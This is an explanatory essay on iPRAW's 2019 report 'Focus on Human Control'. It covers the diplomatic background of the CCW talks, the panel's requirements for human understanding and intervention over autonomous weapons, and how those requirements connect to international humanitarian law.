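# The 2019 iPRAW report "Focus on Human Control" on autonomous weapons

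## What is the report, and what problem was it written to solve?

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an independent group of experts, published *Focus on Human Control* in August 2019. The 21-page report is the fifth in the panel's "Focus on" series. It is about the role people must keep when a weapon can find and attack targets by itself. According to the abstract, the panel discussed what human control the law of armed conflict requires, how human decisions relate to the legal concept of an "attack", and how the circumstances of an operation affect control in practice. The panel had already written about human control, and in this report it linked that work to the law and identified the conceptual questions that remained.

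Diplomats have never agreed on what the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) covers. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems*, describe LAWS as weapons that need no human intervention to select and engage a target. Air defence already works that way, but in simple and clearly structured surroundings, whereas LAWS would operate in complex and changing ones. In *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021), iPRAW instead reserved the term for weapon systems "without sufficient human control over the selection and engagement of targets". Deciding whether a weapon fits that definition requires knowing how much control is sufficient, and *Focus on Human Control* addresses this problem.

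States discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty concluded in 1980. As Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen explain in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, it is an umbrella treaty to which states add protocols, each on a specific kind of weapon. At the end of 2018 it had 125 states parties and five protocols, which cover non-detectable fragments, landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Only the protocol on lasers is a preventive ban. Talks on autonomous weapons began under the CCW in 2014, a year after Christof Heyns, a special rapporteur of the UN Human Rights Council, opposed their development and use. After three informal meetings, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. Its first task, which Bruun quotes in *Intergovernmental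 efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" rather than to negotiate a treaty.

The GGE works and adopts its reports by consensus (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Report on Activities*, 2018), so a few determined states can hold up a text that most others want. In August 2019, the month iPRAW's report appeared, the last meeting of the GGE's session ran until 03:08. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, called the content of the GGE's report from that session disappointing. In 2021 the group could not agree on a report at all, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*. Willing states can conclude a treaty outside the CCW, as they did on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after negotiations there failed to reach consensus.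 But Dahlmann and Dickow point out that such a treaty at first has no legal effect on the states that stay out. By their count, 28 states wanted a ban on LAWS in late 2018, while the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea opposed one. Anyone proposing an idea to the GGE at that time needed one that both camps could at least discuss.

The CCW deals mainly with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and three IHL rules recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to target combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible, both in planning an attack and during it, to verify the target and spare civilians.

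All three call for judgement about a particular situation. Dahlmann and Dickow think this makes them difficult, perhaps impossible, to translate into rules for a machine. They also argue that even if such a translation succeeded one day, the human would remain the legal subject and so would have to make the decision.

### Who wrote it

iPRAW began work in March 2017. The German Federal Foreign Office paid for it, and Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), the Berlin institute where Dahlmann and Dickow worked, organised it. The original plan was modest. iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017) mentions seven meetings over two years, each of two and a half days, with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as co-organiser and the end of 2018 as the finishing date. *Focus on Human Control* thus belongs to the panel's second life. By 2021 iPRAW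 named SWP alone as organiser and expected to run until June 2022.

The panel's members came from several countries and had backgrounds in natural science, engineering, law, ethics, political science and military operational analysis. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and they tried to reach consensus on their recommendations. The panel had no official function in the CCW, and it stated that its findings did not reflect the position of the German or any other government.

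Because engineers, lawyers and military analysts all agreed to the report's wording, it is decent evidence of what a mixed group can accept, which is useful in a forum that itself needs consensus. It is weaker evidence that the wording is right, since groups that draft by consensus tend to leave out what they could not settle. The panel promised in 2017 to highlight the major threads of debate among its members "if necessary", but under the Chatham House Rule outsiders cannot find out who objected to what.

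The report's funding is also a reason to read it with some care. German coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018 committed the government to work for an international ban, and the German ambassador, Michael Biontino, closed the event at which the panel presented its third report in Geneva. This does not show that the ministry steered the findings. If the money had an effect, it more likely influenced the choice of question, because a panel whose stated purpose is to inform "a potential regulation of LAWS" does not start from the view that existing law is enough.

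### How the panel arrived at human control

iPRAW did not begin with human control. It began with a definition of the weapon. In *Focus on Technology and Application of Autonomous Weapons* (2017), the first report of the series, which Dahlmann and Dickow edited, the panel looked at what the technology could and could not do and derived from that the elements of a definition of LAWS. The lasting contribution to the later work was probably a tool, the targeting cycle. This is the sequence of steps by which a military gets from looking for a target to dealing with it, and the panel took the American version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. With the steps laid out like this, one can ask at each of them what a person has to know and decide.

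The second report, from November 2017, used the targeting cycle. iPRAW still called the definition of LAWS a major component of its mission, but most of the report is about the limits of machine learning. The panel preferred to group machine learning under "computational methods" because "artificial intelligence" suggests intention and purpose. In one example, a neural network trained to classify North American birds is used on penguins in Antarctica. The results are unpredictable because the training set, however large and accurate, does not represent the birds the network is now used on. In a targeting cycle, errors compound because each step uses the output of the one before, so an error in finding a target can carry through to engaging it.

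The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed focusing on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. iPRAW agreed with this assessment but widened the focus because it found critical decisions throughout the targeting cycle, including at the end. For example, someone assessing a strike to decide whether to repeat it has to notice if a combatant is now wounded or surrendering, and so no longer a lawful target.

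In the same report, the panel doubted "boxed autonomy", the proposal to let a weapon act alone inside a limited area for a limited time, because conditions inside the area can change. Civilians may walk in, for example, and the panel thought the available methods could not enable a weapon to register that. This judgment of the software dates from 2017 and is not a reliable guide today, but the objection about changing conditions still holds. The panel recommended that regulators consider which decisions a commander may delegate and how to build human control into the design. It also recommended that the commander have a duty to think ahead, set boundaries and oversee the mission.

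Human control became the main subject in the third report, *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* (2018). The panel found that the machine should depend on humans in carrying out the targeting cycle, and that the operator's control must be sufficient to reflect the operator's intention. The second condition is meant to preserve accountability, because it is hard to hold anyone to account for what a weapon did if it does not reflect anyone's intention. Members presented the report at the GGE on 9 April 2018, and Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) describes the event. Ian McLeod told the audience that calling a system autonomous is confusing, because only particular functions can be autonomous. Dickow then set out the scheme that the 2019 report takes up. It requires that people understand the situation and be able to intervene, and that both the weapon's design and the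 procedures for its use make this possible.

The fourth report, *Focus on Ethical Implications for a Regulation of LAWS* (2018), added a reason for human control unrelated to accuracy. Dahlmann and Dickow cite it for the argument that a machine cannot act morally because it does not understand mortality or the value of life. They conclude that killing by such a machine violates the victim's dignity, whether soldier or civilian, and that no technical improvement can change this. The rest of iPRAW's case rests on law and the limits of the technology, so a reader who rejects the argument from dignity can still accept it.

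The panel gathered its advice to states in a 27-page *Concluding Report* (2018) at the end of its first term. In 2019, iPRAW told the GGE that its recent report, presumably this one, had found that inaction was not a viable option, that national reviews of new weapons would not suffice, and that human control had to be the foundation of any policy.

### Why not start by defining autonomy?

By then the panel had turned against its original exercise of trying to separate "automated" from "autonomous" weapons. It explained why to the GGE using two imaginary weapons that both select and engage targets without human intervention. One shoots down incoming munitions. The other also fires back at the place they came from. iPRAW argued that a suitable design and continued supervision after activation could amount to meaningful human control over the interceptor. Before the second weapon counterattacks,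 however, someone has to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgement. The panel thought the two weapons function in the same way, so no line between "automated" and "autonomous" could separate them. It said attempts to draw one were "running the risk of becoming a distraction" and that the GGE should instead describe minimum requirements for human control.

The example is a stronger argument against definitions based on autonomy than against other ways of sorting weapons. The two systems shoot at different things, so a rule about permitted targets could distinguish them without any theory of control. The ICRC (2026) has since proposed rules partly of this kind, including a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on the types of target for all others. It also calls for effective human supervision and timely intervention, so the two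 approaches can be combined, but the panel's statement went slightly too far in suggesting that human control is the only way to approach the problem.

There were also more practical reasons to give up on defining the weapons by their autonomy. A broad definition covers weapons that armed forces already own. Terminal defence systems, for example, have selected and engaged targets without human intervention for decades, as a post on the ICRC's blog (2021) noted. Most CCW members, including Germany, did not want to prohibit those systems. Dahlmann and Dickow considered a cut-off date that would exempt older systems, but recognised that a software update can make an old system more autonomous. They were more worried about assistance systems, which filter the data and prepare the options from which a person chooses. The person formally makes the decision, but it is doubtful whether they can still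 follow how the system produced the options. A scale from "automated" to "autonomous" does not capture this problem.

Others had come to similar conclusions. In its 2018 *statement on the human control of weapons systems*, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) agreed with Estonia and Finland that complex definitions of autonomy were the wrong approach. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, objected that the word "autonomy" makes machines sound like people, and expected any new law to be a positive obligation to retain human control. The GGE kept both approaches on its 2019 agenda, which according to SIPRI had one item on the characterisation of the systems and another on the human element in the use of lethal force.

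The term "human control" may merely replace one undefined term with another. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the British NGO Article 36 with its best-known form, "meaningful human control", although experts convened by ICRAC in Berlin were already warning of a loss of human control in 2010. Roff and Moyes, writing for Article 36, treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept needed further collective definition, and called the phrase as a whole "a space for discussion and negotiation". This openness helps to explain why so many states could endorse it.

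Human control is easier to assess than autonomy, because whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on where one draws the line. Engineers can test, and lawyers can evaluate, whether an operator will learn that civilians have entered the area and can stop the weapon in time, but someone had to write down the requirements.

In a study published in March 2019, five months before *Focus on Human Control*, Dahlmann and Dickow proposed that the German government state what it understood by "human control". The study is not independent of iPRAW, since IFSH, the institute where Dahlmann went on to work, lists her as the former head of the iPRAW project. It is best read as the panel's thinking applied to German policy. Dahlmann and Dickow observed that Germany claimed to want LAWS outlawed but had no working definition of them, and that the defence ministry's 2016 white paper did not mention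 military robotics, whereas the United States had had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012. They suggested that the government could explain its understanding of human control in, for instance, a strategy document from the defence ministry, which could hardly avoid the question as a potential user of such weapons. The document would also set the political and legal framework for autonomous functions in the German armed forces and keep military research within it.

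Dahlmann and Dickow also saw a use for such a text outside Germany. France and Germany disagreed about whether a binding treaty should follow, but both accepted human control, and Dahlmann and Dickow hoped to build a common EU position on that. EU negotiators had meanwhile agreed on wording for the European Defence Fund that denied money to lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over strikes against humans. The phrase was due to enter legislation before states had agreed on what it meant. Dahlmann and Dickow took it to mean that the operator knows enough about the context of use, can realistically assess what the machine is doing and what will follow, and can change it if necessary.

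## What does the report say human control consists of?

iPRAW says human control consists of two minimum requirements, situational understanding and the ability to intervene. Armed forces have to ensure each one through both the weapon's design and the way they use it. Digital Watch reports that at the panel's 2018 event, Dickow described control by design as technical, giving the interface as an example, and control in use as procedural.

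This gives four requirements. Their content comes from that event, iPRAW's 2019 statement to the GGE, and *Human Control in the Use of Force*, a short text that Dahlmann based on the report and wrote for a seminar in Rio de Janeiro.

| | By design | In use |
|---|---|---|
| **Situational understanding** | The interface shows the surroundings and the state of the weapon, and lets the operator see why the weapon produced a particular outcome. | The operator keeps track of both during the operation and watches for changes, malfunctions and hacking. |
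| **Intervention** | The weapon gives people a way to take back control at any time, and stops using force at once if something fails. | The operator or commander reviews the legal assessment and can still change what the weapon does before it engages. |

The four requirements depend on each other. Operators cannot monitor what their screens do not show, and good screens are little help if one tired operator has to watch twenty of them. The requirements for a weapon's design are also hard for outsiders to check. Sauer, a member of the panel, points out that inspecting a weapon from the outside does not reveal how far it depends on human input. To prove it met the requirements, a state would have to disclose software modes, test results and operating procedures, which armed forces are usually reluctant to do.

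### What the operator has to understand

iPRAW told the GGE that the operator must be aware of the environment and of the mode the system is in. The environment matters because it changes. Civilians may enter the area, or a combatant may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and a decision that was lawful at launch can then be unlawful a few minutes later. Awareness of the system lets the operator discover a malfunction or a hack before it has catastrophic effects.

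The panel said the design and interface must let operators see why the system produced a specific outcome, though it did not expect them to understand the software. If a munition recognises military vehicles by heat and shape, for example, its operator needs to know that it compares only those two features, because a bus with a hot engine might also match. The operator does not need to know how the code compares them.

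Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, in a paper for the same seminar, calls such unintended matches "remainder objects". For example, an anti-vehicle mine set to react to anything over 150 kilograms will react to many civilian vehicles as well as military ones. Minor wants commanders to know, before they use a weapon, which unintended objects could trigger it and how its makers built the target profile. With machine learning this may be impossible, because nobody may be able to trace which features of an object trigger the weapon.

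iPRAW's requirement is therefore more demanding than it sounds. It spares the operator from reading code, but designers have to supply an explanation that the operator can use in time. On a strict reading, a weapon whose designers cannot do this lacks control by design, however accurate it is in tests. The requirement has also become harder to meet. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) lists more complex target recognition, cooperating swarms and greater mobility among the reasons why users may not know exactly where and when an attack will take place, or what might trigger it.

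The panel was most specific about failure modes, which it said must, at every stage of the targeting cycle, give the operator enough time and information to understand the situation, make clear what the operator is supposed to do, and include "an immediate halt on the use of force". For example, a weapon might be tracking a truck, lose it behind a building and pick up a similar truck on the other side. In a safe failure mode, the weapon would hold fire, display the last confirmed image next to the new one, and prompt the operator to confirm that both show the same vehicle. Without that prompt, the operator might see only a warning light and have to guess what it means.

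An immediate halt can also endanger the people a weapon protects, for example if a defensive gun stops when a shell is two seconds away. iPRAW's statement makes no exception for such cases, although the panel's example of acceptable automation is a defensive weapon.

Some states had argued that more human control could make targeting less precise. iPRAW replied that precision means hitting a target that someone has already defined, and asked states for examples where autonomy had improved target selection. The panel did not object to automation itself, and thought new techniques often improve human control because they give the operator more frequent updates and a chance to intervene sooner.

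### Why two similar weapons need different control

The panel illustrates the requirements with the example of an interceptor and a weapon that also returns fire. Suppose a mortar shell is flying towards a military base.

The interceptor's radar detects an object, the software compares its speed and heading with a stored profile, and the gun fires without anyone approving that particular shot. People made the important judgement beforehand, when they decided that the gun may shoot down anything approaching the base at that speed and on that course. That judgement depends little on the circumstances of the day, because an incoming shell is a threat wherever it comes from and has nobody on board. iPRAW therefore thinks design and continued supervision can be enough for human control in this case.

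The supervision is necessary because the match can be wrong. Minor notes that some aircraft also fit the radar profile of an inbound missile. Three crew members died during the 2003 war in Iraq when American Patriot batteries destroyed two aircraft from their own side, one a British Tornado and the other an American F/A-18.

The second weapon also calculates where the shell came from. The next step is technically similar, in that the software processes sensor data, produces coordinates and triggers a weapon. But the target is a place on the ground that nobody at the base has seen. The mortar crew may have driven away, or fired from beside an occupied apartment block. Nobody could have assessed the place in advance, because its location was unknown until the shell was in the air. Someone therefore has to find out what is there and make a legal judgement before the weapon fires back.

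So the second weapon's interface would have to show the operator the source of the fire, perhaps through a drone's camera, and the weapon would have to wait for approval. The procedures would have to name someone competent to give that approval. For the interceptor, an operator with a working veto may be enough. If one weapon can do both jobs, a reviewer would learn little from certifying it as a whole and would have to examine each function in the setting where the armed forces mean to use it.

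### Control that depends on context

iPRAW generalised from cases like this. In a passage that Dahlmann took from the report, the panel says that a "one-size-of-control-fits-all" solution is probably out of reach, because it cannot account for all the combinations of environment, operational needs and weapon capabilities. A regulation, binding or not, should instead contain general requirements "to be specified in each case", much as commanders already apply the general rules of IHL to particular attacks. The panel encouraged states to develop and share examples of control by design and in use for different kinds of operation.

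Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, who all worked on iPRAW, later named three factors that determine what is appropriate:

- the parameters of the attack, such as the specified target and the time frame
- the environment of the target
- the interaction between human and machine

If an attack could affect civilians and the weapon operates for days over a large area, humans have to interact closely with the weapon so that commanders can respond to unforeseen events and revise their legal assessment. A weapon that shoots down missiles on the open sea probably needs less supervision than one that stops combatants from crossing a border on land. Dahlmann and colleagues also concluded that MANTIS, a German air defence system, is under sufficient human control in many contexts, even in the mode without human intervention.

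The three factors constrain each other, so planners can adjust any of them. If they cannot supervise a weapon closely, perhaps because the enemy jams the radio link, they can give it a smaller area and less time. This is the "boxed autonomy" that the panel had doubted in 2017. Digital Watch reports that the panel's speakers at the 2018 event placed boxed autonomy at the bottom of a range. At the top, a person needs frequent updates and must act to start the attack. At the bottom, nobody has an immediate understanding of the situation or option to intervene. People collect information and set up safeguards in advance, and the machine follows predefined failure modes if it detects a problem.

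iPRAW told the GGE that such limits can help a commander to mitigate the problematic effects of autonomous functions inside the box, but do not make the system itself more predictable. Some invented numbers may help. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a military one. If ten civilian vehicles drive through the box, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1, and if a thousand do, it is ten. The smaller box prevents most of the harm, but the software is exactly as unreliable as before, and nobody knows any better which vehicle it will get wrong.

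Minor looks at the same limits from the commander's side. Uncertainty about the result grows with the area and duration of use, the complexity of the surroundings, and the age of the commander's information. The two submunitions of a BONUS artillery shell, for example, search about 32,000 square metres, and only for a short time soon after firing. A commander can predict much more about what such a shell will hit than about what a weapon patrolling a district for a week will hit. Limits therefore make the outcome, which the commander has to assess, more predictable. iPRAW's statement is consistent with this only because iPRAW defines predictability as a technical feature of the system. The distinction is still useful because it means that tight limits on use do not excuse a badly tested weapon.

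Boxed autonomy is also hard to reconcile with the panel's minimum requirements. If a person must be able to understand and intervene during the operation, a weapon with boxed autonomy fails, however small its box. The essay *Operationalising human control*, from Grounded Curiosity, takes this stricter view and holds that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control in use. The panel's 2018 presentation treated boxed autonomy as the case with the least human control, which leaves open whether that much control is enough.

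### When the operator defers to the machine or runs out of time

Someone can have plenty of information and a working stop button and still not be in control. According to UNIDIR's *The Human Element in Decisions about the Use of Force* (2020), most people in the debate agree that control should mean more than a chance to abort an attack at the last moment. But iPRAW's requirements may not rule such cases out.

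The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, approaches the problem through psychology. People use fast, automatic reasoning for routine tasks such as riding a bicycle, and slow, deliberate reasoning for things like diplomatic decisions. Deliberate reasoning takes attention and memory, so stress or time pressure easily disrupts it. Operators may then accept whatever the computer proposes and stop looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. In the same paper, which ICRAC published, Sharkey distinguishes five levels of control:

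1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program picks the target and a person has to approve the attack.
4. A program picks the target and a person has limited time for a veto.
5. A program picks the target and starts the attack with no human involvement.

Sharkey considers level 5 unacceptable, but problems appear well before that. At level 2, an operator in a hurry may take the first target on the list. Level 3 encourages automation bias, because approving is easier than looking for a reason to refuse. Level 4 is worse, because the attack goes ahead if the operator hesitates. With an excellent display and a reliable abort switch, an operator at level 3 or 4 could still appear to meet all four of iPRAW's requirements.

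The best reply is that iPRAW asked for operators to understand the situation, which takes more than having information about it. An operator who approves everything on the screen does not understand the situation, so a weapon that regularly leads its operators to do this does not meet the requirement. I think this reply succeeds, but it makes compliance much harder to verify. Besides reading the weapon's specifications, someone would have to test the crews, for instance by feeding false targets into an exercise and counting how many the operators reject.

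More information does not always help. Dahlmann and Dickow warn that too much data can unsettle decision-makers and delay their decisions. Modern systems therefore filter the data, but people who cannot control the filter may have no significant control over the decision, which is the same worry raised about assistance systems. UNIDIR's *Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022) describes the interface as where operators maintain their awareness and can monitor, deactivate or override the weapon. UNIDIR counts this interaction as only one of three kinds of control, alongside limits on the weapon and on where it operates. When human attention is unreliable, control has to depend more on those limits.

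The ICRC (2019) lists "enough time to intervene" as a separate condition for effective supervision, alongside situational awareness and a mechanism for intervening. In its GGE statement, iPRAW demanded enough time only when it discussed failure modes, but a weapon that works perfectly can also leave its operator three seconds to intervene. Grounded Curiosity's essay suggests that armed forces may need to design and use such weapons at human speed. That would solve the problem but give up one of the main military reasons for having them.

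The war in Ukraine shows how strong the pressure against iPRAW's rule is. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions that circle over an area and then strike without human approval in the final stage. If a lost radio link counts as a failure, the rule would require such a munition to stop as soon as the enemy jams it. An army that followed the rule would lose many of its strikes, and its opponent would have a strong reason to jam more.

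### How much control is enough?

Critics of "meaningful human control" complain that it has no threshold, and iPRAW's reliance on context is open to the same complaint. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* asks where the threshold for "meaningful" lies. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls the standard useless and potentially harmful without further refinement, and proposes assessing weapons by time, geography and discernment. Breaking the phrase into parts does not solve this, because the parts are vague too. Eklund, in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observes that "understanding", one of iPRAW's two elements, has no definitive meaning and needs interpretation in each application. A government could therefore accept all of iPRAW's requirements and still conclude that all its weapons have the right amount of control for their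 context.

McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, offers a partial answer. IHL sets no particular degree of human intervention, but people must be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations they normally have in an operation. This requirement sets a minimum that varies with context, as iPRAW wanted. In the mortar example, people clearly cannot meet those obligations if the weapon returns fire before anyone has looked at the source. In harder cases, the minimum is only as clear as the obligations, and each state would still judge its own weapons.

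In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a uniform level of control and accept that a milder form may be enough for some defensive systems. They propose if-then rules that set the level of control a mission requires, on a scale adapted from Sharkey's, based on properties such as the kind of target and environment. The strictest levels are the default, and states may allow less control only for exceptions that they list in an international agreement.

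"Focus on Human Control" also gives a standard for deciding what belongs on the list. Whatever the level of control, a person must still be able to prevent a malfunction from causing an unlawful attack, someone must remain responsible under criminal law, and a moral agent must make the decisions that affect people's lives. An interceptor that shoots only at munitions could plausibly meet this standard. A weapon that returns fire at an unseen place would stay under the default, and its owner could not change that by describing the context favourably. A careful reviewer using iPRAW's approach would reach the same result, but two governments could also examine the same weapon and disagree, with no way to settle the disagreement.

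Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule would be politically difficult to adopt. Sauer describes the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that already selects and attacks radar signatures without human supervision. The rule would make it unlawful until states agreed on an exception, and governments that own such weapons would be unlikely to sign up before then. iPRAW's general requirements are easier to accept because they leave such questions for later. The examples that the panel asked states to share could bring the two approaches closer. Governments could compare new weapons with a collection of agreed cases, which might in time supply entries for a list of exceptions.

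## How does the report connect human control to the law of armed conflict?

iPRAW treats human control as a consequence of international humanitarian law (IHL). If it is right, every state that accepts IHL already owes some human control over its weapons, whether or not it ever signs a new treaty on them. Dahlmann summarised the argument in her text for the Rio seminar, which appeared in FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection from a foundation of the Brazilian foreign ministry. In steps, it goes like this:

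1. IHL addresses people. Commanders and combatants have to judge whether an attack is lawful.
2. They have to do this when they plan the attack and, as far as feasible, while it is under way.
3. Autonomous functions can put a long gap between the last human decision and the use of force.
4. The operator or commander therefore needs to understand the situation and be able to intervene, both before and during the attack.

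Few dispute the premise that IHL addresses people. In August 2019 the NGO Article 36 listed it among the points on which the GGE broadly agreed. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that its textual basis includes Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that requires some precautions of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people can use machines for technical tasks, but they remain accountable for the judgement that the attack is lawful.

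IHL bans attacks on civilians and disproportionate attacks, with no exception for feasibility. Feasibility does limit some other duties, both before and during an attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify a target, and once an attack is under way, the duty to cancel or suspend it if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm excessive also depends on feasibility. Dahlmann's text for FUNAG simplifies this when it says that IHL requires distinction and proportionality during planning, but that in the attack they become, to a certain extent, a question of feasibility. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and a commander who can neither see the target nor reach the weapon can do very little. iPRAW's case for control during the attack rests on the idea that understanding and options for intervention keep precautions feasible after launch.

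### When does an attack begin?

Under Additional Protocol I, an attack is any act of violence against the adversary, whether offensive or defensive. The definition doesn't specify when an attack begins. This hardly matters for a rifle shot, but with an autonomous weapon, hours may pass between the human decision and the violence.

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition at 9:00. At 9:20 an operator sets it to attack any enemy radar in a certain area. At 11:00 a radar switches on and the munition dives at it.

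For iPRAW, the most relevant moment is the final necessary human decision on selecting and engaging a target, not the launch or activation. In the example, this is 9:20. If the munition needed human approval before striking, the moment would move to just before 11:00, even though the launch was the same. The word "necessary" seems to exclude a veto. If the strike goes ahead unless the operator stops it, no further decision is needed, so the most relevant moment would still be 9:20, even if someone watched the screen closely.

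The commander's legal duties depend on when the attack starts. If it starts at 9:20, the commander must finish the legal assessment by then for every radar the munition might find. During the next hundred minutes, the main remaining duty is to cancel or suspend the attack if feasible. If the attack starts only at 11:00, those hundred minutes count as preparation, and the commander must keep verifying targets throughout. The later start seems stricter, but the attack would then begin with a sensor reading rather than a human decision, and the commander could argue that nobody had attacked anyone until 11:00.

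The ICRC's updated *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes nearly the same position as iPRAW on when an attack starts. It places the start at activation, a term iPRAW rejected, but defines activation as the point from which the system needs no human intervention to select and engage targets. In the example, this is again 9:20. The ICRC reasons that people must make the legal assessments and, with an autonomous weapon, can only make them beforehand. It also points to the CCW's protocol on landmines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

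iPRAW's proposal addresses only when an attack starts, not how much one attack may include. Article 36, an NGO, warned in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) that human legal judgement could become meaningless if states construe "an attack" more and more broadly. A month of patrols over a whole province might then count as one attack and need only one decision. Article 36 wants each attack to be limited in space and time, with a separate human decision for each. The ICRC instead counts every occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, so a single activation can begin dozens of attacks, all of which must be lawful. iPRAW's proposal needs one of these additions to prevent a single early decision from covering almost anything.

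### What goes wrong when the last decision comes early

iPRAW sees two problems with an early decision. People choose a class of targets instead of a specific target, and the surroundings can change before the weapon strikes, which may make the original proportionality assessment out of date.

Article 36 explains the first problem by comparing two ways of using force. With most guns and bombs, a person decides where and when the force should arrive. The weapons in this debate apply force to anything that matches a target profile, the set of conditions under which the weapon fires. A profile only approximates the targets its designers had in mind. For example, a British study of anti-vehicle mines found that a skipping child can press down with more than 150 kilograms, a common threshold for setting one off.

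Choosing a class of targets may not satisfy the duty to verify targets. Sari (2026) breaks this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally and singling it out, and concludes that the duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon will engage. If so, a commander who has approved "vehicles with this heat signature" has not yet fulfilled the duty for any particular vehicle.

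Minor's slides in the FUNAG collection compare two existing weapons that help to quantify this. The BONUS shell's two submunitions search 32,000 square metres, equal to a circle with a radius of about 100 metres. The forty submunitions of the CBU-97, an American bomb, search at least 61,000 square metres, or a radius of about 140 metres. The bomb searches roughly twice the area but can make twenty times as many strikes. Both weapons search briefly, soon after use, and are then spent.

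In this example, a road also crosses both areas, and the commander has checked that no civilians are there. Civilian vehicles arrive at random, one every five minutes on average, and one in four matches the target profile. The traffic figures and the longer search times are invented, and neither weapon has search times that long.

| Search time | Civilian vehicles expected to arrive | Expected to match the profile | Chance of at least one match |
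|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.1 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 1 hour | 12 | 3 | 95% |
| 6 hours | 72 | 18 | over 99.9% |

If the search lasts 30 seconds, the commander's check still describes the area fairly well when the submunitions strike. After an hour the check is useless, although the weapon is the same. The number of submunitions then limits the harm. If none are used on military vehicles first, two submunitions can hit at most two civilian vehicles, but forty could hit all 18 that match in six hours, without anyone having judged those vehicles individually.

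A larger area raises another legal difficulty. A few tanks in one field are plausibly a single target, but Minor's slides suggest that a commander who sends one weapon to search for tanks scattered across a town may be treating clearly separate military objectives as one, which IHL forbids in populated areas.

### Could the weapon do the checking itself?

If human assessments go out of date, designers could have the weapon update them, for instance by holding fire when it recognises an ambulance. IHL does not rule this out in principle. SIPRI (2023) found that states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to support, inform and carry out parts of the judgements the law requires, although this reliance has limits.

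Article 36 objects that IHL presumes people and objects to be civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. A list of protected shapes reverses this presumption, because the weapon may attack anything it does not recognise as protected. Civilians then have to make themselves recognisable. Many kinds of vehicle can also serve as ambulances. Commanders might even come to rely on such a function and attack in places they know less about.

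The objection is weaker when the setting is simple. Article 36 accepts that a ship's missile defence could usefully stop firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, but suggests that operators estimating civilian harm should not assume such functions will work. This seems right, because a function that sometimes prevents a wrongful strike is worth having as long as it does not make a doubtful attack look acceptable beforehand.

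### Does the law require a way to intervene?

iPRAW's opponents can accept that people must apply the law and still deny that this requires a way to intervene during the attack. McFarland, who finds no fixed type or degree of intervention in IHL, observes that armed forces already use weapons they cannot control after release. Operators cannot steer every missile in flight, and mines may lie unsupervised for a long time. He therefore treats intervention as a form of risk management. The person responsible has to watch for developments that would unacceptably increase the risk of breaking the law, and be able to respond to them. Some of these risks are peculiar to autonomous weapons, such as a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop.

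On this view, iPRAW overstates existing law when it says that autonomous functions call for control before and during the attack. iPRAW can reply that it also lets the level of control depend on context. The two needs McFarland derives from the law, enough information and enough ability to affect the weapon's behaviour, are also almost the same as iPRAW's two requirements. They still disagree about whether the ability to intervene can ever fall to zero. McFarland's approach seems to allow this if the risk is low enough, whereas iPRAW calls options for intervention a minimum requirement.

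The duty to cancel an attack covers only what is feasible, so a manufacturer could apparently remove the duty by leaving out the abort function. The ICRC answers that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify failing to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a slower weapon could do the job and would let someone stop the strike in time, the rules on precautions may require the commander to choose it. This gives iPRAW's conclusion better legal support than the argument Dahlmann summarised, but it does not produce a general rule, because sometimes no suitable alternative exists.

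Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studies military targeting, and others object to focusing on the final decision and instead locate human control in the whole targeting process. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud does not see the target and relies on staff who chose and checked it earlier. Such planned operations allow more time for rigorous analysis, as a text on Digital Watch notes, so the last person to decide may well know the least. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, drew on recent US operations to argue for a similarly wide framework. It recommended that the CCW focus on the outcome of fewer inadvertent engagements rather than on processes such as human control.

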